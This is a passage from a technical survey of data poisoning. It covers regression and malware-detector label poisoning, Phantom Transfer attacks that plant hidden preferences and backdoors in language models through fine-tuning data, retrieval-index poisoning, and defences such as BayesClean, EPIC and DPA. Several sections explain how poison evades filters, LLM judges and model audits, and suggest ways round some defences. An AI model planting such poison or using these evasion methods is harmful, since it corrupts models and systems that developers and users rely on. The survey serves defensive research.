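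TRIM relies on poisoned points having larger errors than genuine ones. In his doctoral thesis, Carnerero Cano (2024), in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, studies when this stops being true. He defines "poisonability" as the number of poisoned points at which both groups have the same mean error under the poisoned model. In the example, the mean squared errors are equal when the poison's share of the training set is

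½(1 − σ²/r²).

At r = 5, the poison has to make up 48% of the data, but at r = 1.5 it needs only 28%. TRIM can fail well below these fractions, because it compares the errors of individual points, and many genuine points have errors far above the average.

### One attack for several defences

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues claim that the attacker doesn't need to adapt the attack to a particular defence. They optimise the poison against an unprotected model, and the same poison evades defences that work in quite different ways.

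Carnerero-Cano and colleagues based R on the model's errors because the leading defences delete points with large losses or large gradients. The attack is therefore adapted to that family of defences, though not to any one of them. R ignores how unusual a point's features are, and the tests included no pure feature filter, such as the L2 or k-NN filter, so they don't show whether the attack would evade one. The results also understate what a better-informed attacker could do, since an attacker who knew the defender used TRIM could choose the distance that does the most damage after TRIM's deletions.

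### BayesClean

BayesClean, the defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation covers both the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the model's weights, and it grows when poisoned points conflict with genuine ones. The defender keeps every point within 0.5 standard deviations of its predicted mean, sets aside those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and deletes the rest. The defender doesn't need trusted data or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

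In the experiments, the defender also deleted the points set aside for inspection, which makes the rule very strict. Under a bell curve, only 38% of genuine points lie within half a standard deviation of the mean, so about 97 of the 253 Boston houses would remain. (The printed condition is |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5σ|, with μ the prediction and σ its standard deviation. That isn't an interval around the prediction, so the formula doesn't match the description.)

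In the example with poison at r = 1.5, a half-width of 0.5 standard deviations is about 0.54. The poison is 1.2 above the fitted line, so BayesClean would delete all of it. But the line would only drop from 0.30 to about 0.27, because the interval is centred on the shifted line and keeps more genuine points from above the clean line than from below it. This is still much better than deleting the largest errors.

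BayesClean did about as well as the other defences when there was little poison or the attack was crude. It outperformed most of them once the poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the training set, including against stealthy attacks. It was usually competitive on neural networks, but defences there often did more harm than good. DUTI, which checks the data against a small trusted set, also did well, except on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test BayesClean against an attacker who knew about it.

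### Wrong labels from antivirus software

Developers who train malware detectors need labels for hundreds of thousands of files, too many to analyse by hand. They often use the verdicts of antivirus engines as labels, and many get these from VirusTotal, a service that runs each uploaded file through more than 70 engines. Anyone can upload a file, and it may end up in training data together with its verdict.

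*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bi-Iocane, an attack that makes antivirus engines mislabel the files used to train a malware detector. The engines still rely heavily on known patterns, while a learned detector classifies a file by its features as a whole. A very small change can therefore reverse an engine's verdict but leave the features the detector uses almost the same. The developers then train on files that resemble malware but are labelled "harmless", or the other way round. This targeted attack makes the detector miss a chosen piece of malware or raise a false alarm about a chosen harmless program. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector.

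Yang and colleagues trained eight detectors on 241,070 Windows files and attacked 60 targets, half of them malware. They took the labels from Microsoft Defender in one set of tests and from 13 engines combined in the other, where a file counted as harmless only if all 13 agreed. With 100 poisoned files per target, the detectors misclassified 97.9% of the targets under the Defender labels and 92.1% under the combined labels. On ordinary files, their F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, fell by an average of at most 0.15 percentage points.

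Yang and colleagues emphasise that they poisoned only 0.06% of the training data per target. Attacking 60 targets at once took 3.7% in total. But when they attacked one target at a time, first a malware file and then a harmless program, 0.06% was enough to fool all eight detectors.

The attack worked less well on VirusTotal itself. An average of 25.9 engines flagged the altered harmless programs, up from none, which is enough for most developers to label them as malware. An average of 29.4 engines still flagged the altered malware, down from 52.4, so nobody would label it harmless. Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker could cause false alarms through VirusTotal, but hiding malware worked only with their own set of 13 engines.

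### Six defences against Bi-Iocane

Yang and colleagues then applied six defences to the data with 100 poisoned files per target. Five are filters that delete the most suspicious 5% of each class: spectral signatures, the sphere and slab filter of Steinhardt and colleagues, a loss-based filter, and two filters designed for backdoors, SCAn and Beatrix. The sixth, DPA, splits the training data into five parts, trains a detector on each, and combines their votes.

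The table gives the percentage of targets that the attack still caused to be misclassified. The averages are calculated from the eight detectors' results, because the averages that Yang and colleagues print for the defences differ from these by up to 1.9 points.

| Defence | Defender labels | Labels from 13 engines | Largest fall for one detector, 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 92.1 | – |
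| Spectral signatures | 94.2 | 87.1 | 15.0 points |
| Sphere and slab | 92.3 | 85.0 | 18.3 points |
| Beatrix | 90.2 | 84.6 | 18.3 points |
| Loss | 90.0 | 82.9 | 45.0 points |
| SCAn | 94.0 | 84.8 | 23.3 points |
| DPA | 90.4 | 86.6 | 16.3 points |

Every defence reduced the attack's average success rate, but none by more than 10 percentage points, or six of the 60 targets. The loss filter did best under both sets of labels. It helped most on IMCFN, a detector that turns files into images, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 55%. In a few other cases, a defence made the attack slightly more successful.

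The poison made up less than 4% of the data, and the filters deleted enough files that they could have removed all of it. Yang and colleagues report only how often the attack succeeded, not how much poison each filter caught, but their tests with smaller doses allow a rough estimate. Under the combined labels, the attack succeeded 82.1% of the time with 25 poisoned files per target and 83.3% with 50. With the loss filter it succeeded 82.9% of the time, about what would be expected if the filter had removed half to three quarters of the poison.

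According to Yang and colleagues, the results are weak because most of these defences look for files with unusual features, an abnormal loss or a common trigger. The poisoned files have no trigger, and their features are close to those of real programs. Each target's poisoned files are also near-copies of one another, so they form a tight cluster, like the poison in the attacks on linear classifiers. For DPA, five parts are too few, because each part gets about 20 of the 100 poisoned files, the same concentration as in the undivided data.

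The near-copies could also be the attack's weak point. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers look for groups of very similar files and limit how many of them enter the training data, but did not test this. With five poisoned files per target, the attack still succeeded 56% of the time under the combined labels, so the limit would have to be strict.

### An ensemble that removed most of the poison

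Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, got a much better result with a different kind of filter. They simulated a company that keeps adding new files to its training data. Three models check each file first, one using the distribution of its bytes, another its text and libraries, and the third its structure. The file is added only if all three agree. This ensemble filtered out 95.6% of the most heavily modified malware and kept 84.5% of the clean files.

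Nearly all of the success came from the structural model, which caught 94.2% of the modified files by itself. It detects 93.3% of ordinary malware, so the modifications apparently had no effect on it. The other two models caught only 25.0% and 18.4% of the modified files, although they detect about 90% of ordinary malware.

The 95.6% applies only to the heaviest modifications, which added an average of about 760 kilobytes to each file. The lightest modifications did the most harm in training. When files with these modifications were added to the training data and labelled as harmless, the share of malware that the company's detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. With the heaviest modifications, it fell only to 93.1%. Dolejš and colleagues call the lightest modifications highly detectable by the ensemble when discussing the results, but in the conclusion they describe only the heavier ones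 as easy to detect.

Even the fall to 86.0% is less serious than it looks, because the poison mainly led to a higher threshold for calling a file malware, which the company could lower again. The detector's false alarm rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and its overall ability to rank malware above harmless files hardly changed.

In the two malware studies, Dolejš and colleagues measure how much poison the filter removes, while Yang and colleagues measure how often the attack succeeds afterwards. If a filter removed 95.6% of the poison in Bi-Iocane, four or five of the 100 files per target would remain. Judging by the test with five files, the attack might still succeed on about half of the targets.

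The most important difference is probably the data the filters relied on. Yang and colleagues applied theirs to training data that already contained the poison, mostly looking for unusual files. Dolejš and colleagues used three models trained on a separate set of files to check whether each new file's content fitted the label "harmless". Bi-Iocane might do badly against such a check, because its poisoned files keep nearly the same features as the originals, and detectors trained on clean data had classified all of the originals correctly. A model trained without the poison would therefore probably give these files their correct labels, though neither study tested this.

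The check wrongly holds back 15.5% of clean files. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. A company that received that many genuine files would have to examine about 87,000 of them each day by other means or do without them.

It also needs a set of files whose labels the attacker hasn't corrupted, which may be hard to find. Dolejš and colleagues took part of their data from EMBER2024, a public collection of malware and harmless files. According to Yang and colleagues, the labels in the original EMBER collection came from VirusTotal.

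## Poisoned fine-tuning data for language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of the behaviour its developers want, usually prompts paired with answers. The filter that worked best on malware checked whether each file's content fitted its label, but fine-tuning examples often have no comparable label to check. A prompt such as "tell me a story" has many acceptable answers, so a poisoned answer can also be a good one.

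### Filters for text

Defenders have several ways to look for abnormal text or to neutralise it:

- A perplexity filter deletes text with improbable wording. A language model gives each word a probability p, based on the words before it, and the perplexity is exp(average of −log p). At a perplexity of 41, the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 41 equally likely words.
- An embedding filter turns each example into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The defender can then look for outliers with the same methods as for images, such as spectral signatures.
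- A second language model can act as a judge that reads every example and flags the suspicious ones.
- Paraphrasing deletes nothing. Another model rewords every answer, in the hope that the content survives and any hidden signal does not.

Perplexity filters catch attacks only when the text isn't fluent. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, measured the perplexity of documents meant to manipulate a search index. Text that an optimiser had assembled piece by piece had a median perplexity of about 32,000, compared with 41 for ordinary documents, and a filter that flags 1% of ordinary documents caught all of it. Fluent sentences worked just as well for the attacker, but their median perplexity was 33 and the filter caught none of them.

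### A preference hidden in concise answers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated outputs. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers develops the same preference. The effect almost disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families, which limited its use as an attack.

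In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect across model families with ordinary text. The teacher model answers everyday questions while favouring some person, country or religion, and the attacker keeps only the answers that don't visibly show this preference. One answer in the pro-British data defines an API as "A software intermediary."

In one threat model, an AI lab fine-tunes a model on outside data to make its answers more concise. The attacker wants the model to become concise as expected, but also to favour a target. The lab can filter the data before training and audit the model afterwards. The four main targets, chosen arbitrarily, were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teacher models were Google's open model Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The student models were the same two models, plus GPT-4.1 Mini and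 OLMo-2-13B. The prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions.

Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite president" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on the Gemma teacher's poisoned data named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. The rate ranged from 2% for the OLMo student with Stalin as the target to 92% for the Gemma student with Reagan as the target.

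### A suspicious defender and an informed one

Draganov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defender. The basic defender suspects poisoning but knows neither the method nor the target. The "oracle" defender knows both, which no real defender would. The six main defences were:

- random removal of 10% of the examples, as a comparison,
- a basic word-frequency filter, which deletes examples containing words that are much more common than in the original Alpaca answers,
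- an oracle word-frequency filter, which compares the data with clean answers from the same teacher, so that the poison is the only difference,
- a basic judge, GPT-5.1-mini, which looks for suspicious themes in up to 1,000 examples and then checks every example for them,
- an oracle judge, the same model with a full description of the attack, the target and the signs to look for,
- paraphrasing of every answer by GPT-5.1-mini.

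The table shows results for data from the Gemma teacher. Each success rate is an average over four students and four targets. The success rate without a defence is calculated from the individual results.

| Defence | Examples deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
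| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | none | 36% |

Random removal should not make the attack stronger, so a difference of five points is probably chance. By that standard, none of the four filters had a clear effect. Paraphrasing reduced success by about a third, but the effect was very uneven. For GPT-4.1 Mini, success with Reagan as the target was 24% after paraphrasing and 78% after random removal, but with the United Kingdom as the target it was 52% after paraphrasing and 36% after random removal.

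The filters did work against some other attacks. Both basic filters caught every example of an older attack that uses the nonsense word "BadMagick" as a trigger. An informed judge caught all 2,070 examples from two other attacks, in which the poisoned answers contain a code, such as a flower's name that stands for the answer to a multiple-choice question.

The oracle judge is a weaker test than it sounds, because the attackers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, with similar instructions to remove every answer in which it detected any favour towards the target. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

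### When all the data are poisoned

In these experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. Deleting 5% of such a data set leaves the rest poisoned. The results don't show how well the filters would find a few per cent of poison among clean data, which is the usual problem in this field.

Poisoning a few per cent of the data would probably not be enough for this attack. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, so the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about the work, they report that a data set with half poisoned answers to open-ended prompts and half clean answers had no effect. The attack worked again when they replaced the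 clean half with the biased teacher's answers to narrow questions, such as sums.

A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues had found the opposite for backdoors, which required a roughly constant number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the data set. A reader of the post suggested a plausible explanation. Clean data never contain a rare trigger, so training on them does not weaken the model's response to it, but clean answers do counteract a general preference.

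Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes the model favour Catholicism when a prompt mentions Reagan. Half of the 50,000 training examples were clean, so this is a fairer test of filtering. The backdoor still survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing. The reverse backdoor, in which mentioning Catholicism makes the model favour Reagan, worked much less well.

### Weak in each example, clear in the average

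Some readers suspected that a few revealing answers passed on the preference. The pro-Stalin data, for example, often mentioned "forging ahead". Draganov and colleagues reply that the attack still worked after the oracle judge removed anything that seemed related to the target. They admit that they can't identify the poison in the data even when they know the target.

One of the paper's own tests suggests that single examples do contain a weak signal. A classifier trained on thousands of examples from the clean data and each of the four poisoned data sets correctly identified which of the five a new example came from 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the pro-Stalin data best, and deleting the examples it flagged reduced that attack's success on GPT-4.1 Mini to zero. The other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

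A filter that scores answers one at a time can miss such a signal. Suppose poisoning shifts some measure of an answer's wording by 0.05 standard deviations. A threshold that deletes 5% of clean answers then deletes about 5.5% of poisoned ones, hardly better than deleting at random. But averaging over 10,000 answers reduces the random error to 0.01 standard deviations, a fifth of the shift.

Four embedding filters also failed: spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. After filtering, the attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded 30% to 82% of the time, compared with 36% to 78% after random removal. A filter such as TraceGuard, which looks for repeated phrases, would probably find few of them.

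In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) computed an embedding of every answer, subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the data set. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to this average. When they knew which teacher had written the data and had a clean version of it, those terms included one related to the true target in 97% of cases. For targets that a data set did not have, a related term appeared in 7% of cases. When the teacher was unknown, the figures were 57% and 11%.

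The closest words also suggest what the signal is. With one version of the method, the pro-British data from GPT-4.1 lay close to "telly" and "bloke", and that from Gemma close to "Antiques" and "Vintage". This fits Draganov and colleagues' tentative explanation that models learn common associations between wording and subjects during their original training. It would also explain why open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in wording, produce stronger poison.

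For this attack, the sample-level filters mostly missed a signal that was present in the data. Jürß and Liò's method finds the topic but not whether the data favour or oppose it, and they tested it only on fully poisoned data with a single target. It also doesn't identify examples to delete, so a defender who gets a warning would have to discard the data set or have a trusted model rewrite the answers. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) likewise aims to predict unwanted behaviour from a whole data set before training, and leaves the search for individual examples to later work.

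Averages may not reveal every attack in this family. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) examined a model's average activations and gradients on number sequences. The gradients revealed the teacher's preference when it came from a direct change to the teacher's activations, but neither measure revealed it when it came from a prompt, as in Phantom Transfer. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference can pass from teacher to student even through faithful paraphrases of text that contradicts it. For example, the student's preference for dolphins rose by about 18 percentage points. The evidence for this comes only from students built on the same model as their teacher.

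### Checking the model instead of the data

Draganov and colleagues also audited the trained models. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another at length, gave models with the pro-Reagan preference about the same scores as an unpoisoned Gemma model. When the auditors instead asked simple questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", a GPT-5 judge concluded that something was wrong in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of the unpoisoned model. The judge seldom identified the problem, and it mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of evaluations of any trained model.

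The backdoored models were harder to detect. Direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 20% of evaluations for three of the student models, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The figure for Gemma was 80%, but even there the judge never recognised a backdoor.

An oracle defender, who knows that the target is Reagan, could check for the ordinary attack much more easily by asking the trained model for its favourite president, as Draganov and colleagues did to measure success. Side effects such as lower test scores could also alert a defender. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 23% to 36% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on poisoned data from Gemma, but 56% after training on clean data from Gemma. The difference was smaller with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, so an attacker could probably limit the drop in scores by choosing a better teacher.

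Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, search the model's weights for an unknown preference. The defender takes several data sets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks, fine-tunes the same base model separately on each, and records how the weights change. The teacher's preference should change them in nearly the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how the changes vary between data sets, the preference should lie roughly in the direction S⁻¹Δ̄.

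In the simplest case, this means dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. A skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4, while a preference with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100. The defender can exaggerate the change in that direction, see what the model starts talking about, and remove it. The method recovered hidden animal preferences without any hint of what they were, and removing them hardly affected the model's performance on its tasks. But the teacher and student shared a base model, and Egan and colleagues did not test the method on Phantom Transfer.

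### Poisoning a search index instead of a model

Many applications look up documents before they answer. They compute an embedding of the user's question, retrieve the ten or so documents with the closest embeddings, and give these to a language model along with the question. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can influence the answers without changing the model. Deleting those documents ends the attack, whereas a poisoned model usually needs retraining.

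Pathak and Sharma attacked a filter they had proposed earlier. The filter compares each new document with 5,570 sample questions and rejects any that would rank among the top results for too many of them. It therefore does not stop ten documents that are relevant only to the same question and together fill its top ten results. In a test on a collection of 100,000 documents, a language model then repeated the attacker's false claim for 88% of the targeted questions.

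A defender can also examine new documents as a group. This makes a tight cluster easy to spot, unlike in the concentrated attacks on linear classifiers, so the attacker has to spread the documents out a little. Combining two group filters reduced the attacker's share from ten places to an average of 4.5. Stricter thresholds didn't reduce it further, even when the filters were allowed to flag 10% of legitimate uploads.

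Pathak and Sharma argue that no filter of this kind can do much better. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of legitimate batches on a narrow topic. For any filter that sees only the documents' embeddings and the sample questions,

(share of attacks caught) − (share of legitimate batches flagged) ≤ TV(A, B),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any event. Being flagged is one such event, so the inequality follows at once. If TV is 0.03, a filter that flags 1% of legitimate uploads catches at most 4% of attacks.

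The argument therefore depends on TV being close to zero. As evidence, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every feature they thought such a filter could compute. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 4.2% of attacks. But it confused attacks only with legitimate batches that Pathak and Sharma had moved to the same kind of sparsely covered region. It separated attacks perfectly from real batches in their natural positions. The experiment doesn't establish how often genuine uploads land in such regions, which is crucial to the argument, and it can't rule out a better classifier.

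The claim that every filter on incoming data must fail is too broad, because the proof doesn't cover filters that analyze the text or check who submitted it. In the 88% test, all ten documents for a question stated that the correct answer was the same meaningless code, which a filter that compared their text could easily detect.

Once people start using the index, the defender can also see which questions retrieve each document. Many different questions retrieve a genuine new batch on a narrow topic, but very few besides the target question retrieve the attacker's documents. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that looks for recent documents retrieved by very few distinct questions. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack at a false alarm rate of 1%.

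An attacker who knew about this detector could target popular questions, add the documents slowly until they no longer count as recent, or submit fake questions to simulate demand. Pathak and Sharma describe these countermeasures but leave defending against them to future work.

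## How later robust training methods have been tested

An attacker who knows about a detector or a robust training method can plan around it. Sever's designers tested it on poison made with the method of Koh and colleagues, which evades filters but does not account for Sever. Designers of later methods could use the same attacks, but Koh and colleagues built them to raise the overall error of linear classifiers, while much of the later work protects neural networks against targeted attacks and backdoors.

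### Later uses of the three attacks

*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) compares robust SVMs with outlier removal under a min-max attack and a label-flipping attack. If a defender knows that z of the training points are poisoned, the ideal robust SVM deletes the z points whose removal leaves the widest gap between the classes. The paper proves that even a simplified version of this problem with a single class is NP-complete, so there is almost certainly no fast algorithm that always solves it. Practical methods find a local optimum instead.

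Ding and colleagues analyse outlier removal with DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense regions of data. The defender keeps the large dense regions and deletes isolated points and small clusters. This targets Koh and colleagues' use of repeated emails, since 62 copies of one email are still a small cluster next to 2,000 genuine emails. But the genuine emails have to be dense enough to form a large region. Ding and colleagues show that the number of emails this takes depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the emails vary, and not on the number of features. If the intrinsic dimension is high, genuine data are sparse everywhere and the attacker can hide poisoned emails more easily.

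Suya and colleagues used the three attacks to compare data sets, not robust training methods. For logistic regression with 3% poison, the error rose by 33.1 percentage points on Enron and 6.8 on Dogfish, but by at most 2.5 on Adult and the two safest digit pairs. The results for SVMs were similar. Good results on MNIST-1-7 alone are therefore weak evidence that a defence works, because the attacks did little damage there even without one.

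The same problem arises with neural networks. The min-max attack hardly affected the small network that Lu and colleagues tried it on, so almost any defence would have seemed to stop it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) cite Koh and colleagues as evidence that filters fail, then test their own methods on other attacks. Those attacks are a reasonable choice, but Geiping and colleagues also conclude that an attacker can use any measure of abnormality to make poison that scores low on it, and this applies to robust training too.

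### What makes a test informative

A defence is only as good as its worst result, so a test should cover many attack settings and report the worst. Sever kept the error on the Enron data set low under most attacks, but a few raised it much more, which an average would have hidden. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports averages for a robust SVM called K-LID-SVM over poison rates from 0% to 30%, which include the case with no attack. By this measure, K-LID-SVM did better than the other defences on most data sets, by up to 2.9%.

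Testing a defence against many ready-made attacks does not replace optimising an attack against that defence. Even an optimised attack gives only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) presents an attack that lowers average accuracy on every data set in its tests, but its solutions are local optima, so a better attack may exist. The attack maximises the loss on the clean training data, while the evaluation counts errors on test data. Accuracy can therefore stop falling as the amount of poison grows, even though the training loss is still rising.

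A fair comparison tests existing defences as carefully as the new one, including with a realistic training run. Some defences are so slow that researchers shorten training to compare them, which may make a defence look better than it would after full training. Yang and colleagues found that the targeted attack Witches' Brew succeeded 25% of the time when the network made 40 passes over the data, but 45% with the standard 200 passes.

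A test also has to report how much a defence reduces accuracy on clean data. One defence in the same comparison adds noise to every training step to limit the influence of any single example. It cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 2%, but accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 95% to 81%, a loss few developers would accept to prevent an attack that may never happen.

### Training on home-made poison

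Adversarial training is an established defence against attacks on a finished model. The defender alters each training image so that the network misclassifies it, then trains on the altered image with the right label. Geiping and colleagues adapt this to poisoning by having the defender poison their own data throughout training:

1. The defender takes a small batch of photos and splits it at random. A share s of the photos will carry poison, and the rest act as targets.
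2. They choose a false label for the targets, namely the most common label among the photos that will carry poison.
3. They alter those photos with five steps of Witches' Brew, so that training on them would push the network towards the false label.
4. They train on the whole batch with its original labels, and go on to the next batch.

The network thus trains on the correctly labeled targets together with poison designed to make it misclassify them. The defender doesn't have to find any real poison or have trusted data. They can also craft poison against the network they are training, whereas a real attacker has to use a substitute network and hope that the poison also works on the victim's. This is why five steps are enough for the defender, while the original attack uses 250.

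Geiping and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. They judged that the attacker does best to train the substitute network with the same defence and settings as the defender, so that the two networks are more alike. They also tried adding the defence's own poisoning steps while optimising the poison, but this weakened the attack.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with s = 75%. Bullseye Polytope alters photos so that their features surround the target's, Poison Frogs alters them so that their features lie on top of the target's, and MetaPoison simulates several steps of the defender's training. In the last two columns, the defender trained either on the attack being tested or on Witches' Brew.

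| Attack | What the defender trains | No defence | Defence trained on the same attack | Defence trained on Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | New network | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | New network | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an existing network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
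| Hidden trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training on Witches' Brew also protected the network against the other attacks, so the defender may not have to guess exactly which attack to expect. But each figure comes from about 20 trials, and an attack that fails in all 20 could still have a true success rate of up to 14%.

Against backdoors that use a visible patch, the defense's success depended on which patches the defender trained on. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 pixel patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, on 5% of the training photos. When the defender trained on patches of random noise, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 30% with the checkerboard, but only from 80% to 66% with the logo. Training on patches cut from other photos lowered both rates to about 26%.

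Geiping and colleagues gave the filters an advantage by supplying the exact number of poisoned photos. When the defender retrained only the last layer, the spectral signatures and activation clustering filters both stopped Bullseye Polytope completely and kept accuracy above 91%, while adversarial training left the attack with a 10% success rate and reduced accuracy to 88.6%. However, the poison was not designed to evade either filter, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who expects one.

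Yang and colleagues later repeated the test with Witches' Brew on 20 poisoned data sets. The attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence. Adversarial training reduced that rate to 35% at s = 25%, 10% at s = 50% and zero at s = 75%. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.0%. In a companion test, that setting lengthened training from 15 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

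### Dropping isolated points during training

Yang and colleagues propose a faster method, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), based on their finding that most of the poisoned photos in Witches' Brew have no effect. Of 500 poisoned photos, about 40 (8%) were enough for the attack to work, and it failed without them. An attacker who may change each pixel only slightly can't make most photos match the gradient of the mislabelled target. This is easier when the defender retrains only the last layer, because the gradient then has far fewer dimensions, and about 90% of the poisoned photos were effective in that case.

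The effective photos start out as different genuine photos, so their gradients approach the target's by different routes. Early in training, each of them therefore has a gradient unlike those of its own class and unlike those of the other poisoned photos. EPIC looks for such loners:

1. The defender trains the network normally for 10 to 30 passes over the data.
2. In each class, they choose a set of representative photos, the medoids, so that every photo's gradient lies close to some medoid's. To save time, they use only the gradient at the input of the last layer.
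3. They assign each photo to its nearest medoid and delete every medoid that represents only itself.
4. They resume training and repeat steps 2 and 3 every few passes.

If the medoids make up 10% of the data, a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 photos has 500 medoids, each representing ten photos on average. Sever deletes points whose gradients pull strongly in a common direction, whereas EPIC deletes points whose gradients are unlike those of other points.

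The table gives results for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data poisoned and each pixel value changed by at most 8. The percentage after EPIC is the share of medoids.

| Defence | Passes over the data | Attack success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Spectral signatures | 40 | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min |
| Adversarial training, s = 50% | 40 | 1% | 90.7% | 122 min |
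| EPIC, 10% | 40 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |
| EPIC, 20% | 40 | 1.3% | 89.0% | 19 min |
| None | 200 | 45% | 95.0% | 78 min |
| Spectral signatures | 200 | 10% | 93.0% | 202 min |
| EPIC, 10% | 200 | 2.3% | 92.5% | 110 min |
| EPIC, 30% | 200 | 0.7% | 87.1% | 88 min |

EPIC protected the network about as well as adversarial training did, in less than a fifth of the time. With 200 passes, even the mildest setting raised the error on ordinary photos from 5% to 7.5%, and the strictest raised it to 13%, though Yang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight. When the defender retrained only the last layer, EPIC cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% without lowering accuracy. It did less well against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with no visible trigger in the training photos, cutting its success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%.

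The paper also proves that if deleting the isolated photos changes the overall gradient only a little, training proceeds much as it would on the full data. This theorem concerns accuracy and gives no guarantee of security, because it does not bound the effect of the remaining poison.

Yang and colleagues discuss an adaptive attack but do not include one in their main experiments, most of which used poisoned data sets published by the attacks' creators. They recognise that an adaptive attacker would need to make the effective photos form clusters. They think this would take too much computation or weaken the poison, because the photos would have to keep similar gradients throughout training. They leave open whether a better choice of starting photos could help the attacker.

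Their attacker can only alter photos already in the training set. An attacker who can add photos might evade EPIC much more easily by submitting every effective photo twice, with a little noise on the second copy, which also defeats the k-NN filter. The two copies would have almost the same gradient, so one would probably become a medoid that represents the other, and EPIC would keep both.

EPIC would probably also do little against some newer poisoning attacks. In Phantom Transfer, a 2026 attack on language models, every training example carries a weak trace of the same preference, so there may be no isolated examples for EPIC to delete.

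### Voting over separate parts of the data

The third kind of defence comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a certain size. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into k parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions on each test input by vote. DPA limits how many models each poisoned example can affect, without trying to recognise the poison.

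Suppose 1,200 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a handwritten digit: 900 vote for 7, 200 for 1, and 100 for other digits. Each poisoned image ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from 7 to 1, which cuts the lead of 700 by two. After 349 poisoned images, the result is at worst 551 to 549, and the answer is still 7. A 350th could produce a tie, which would change the answer to 1 because ties go to the lower digit.

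In general, if the winning class c has n(c) votes, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker adds or deletes at most

ρ = ⌊(n(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of [n(c′) + t]) / 2⌋

examples, where t is 1 if class c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives (900 − 201)/2, rounded down to 349. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one addition, so the same vote tolerates 174 altered images.

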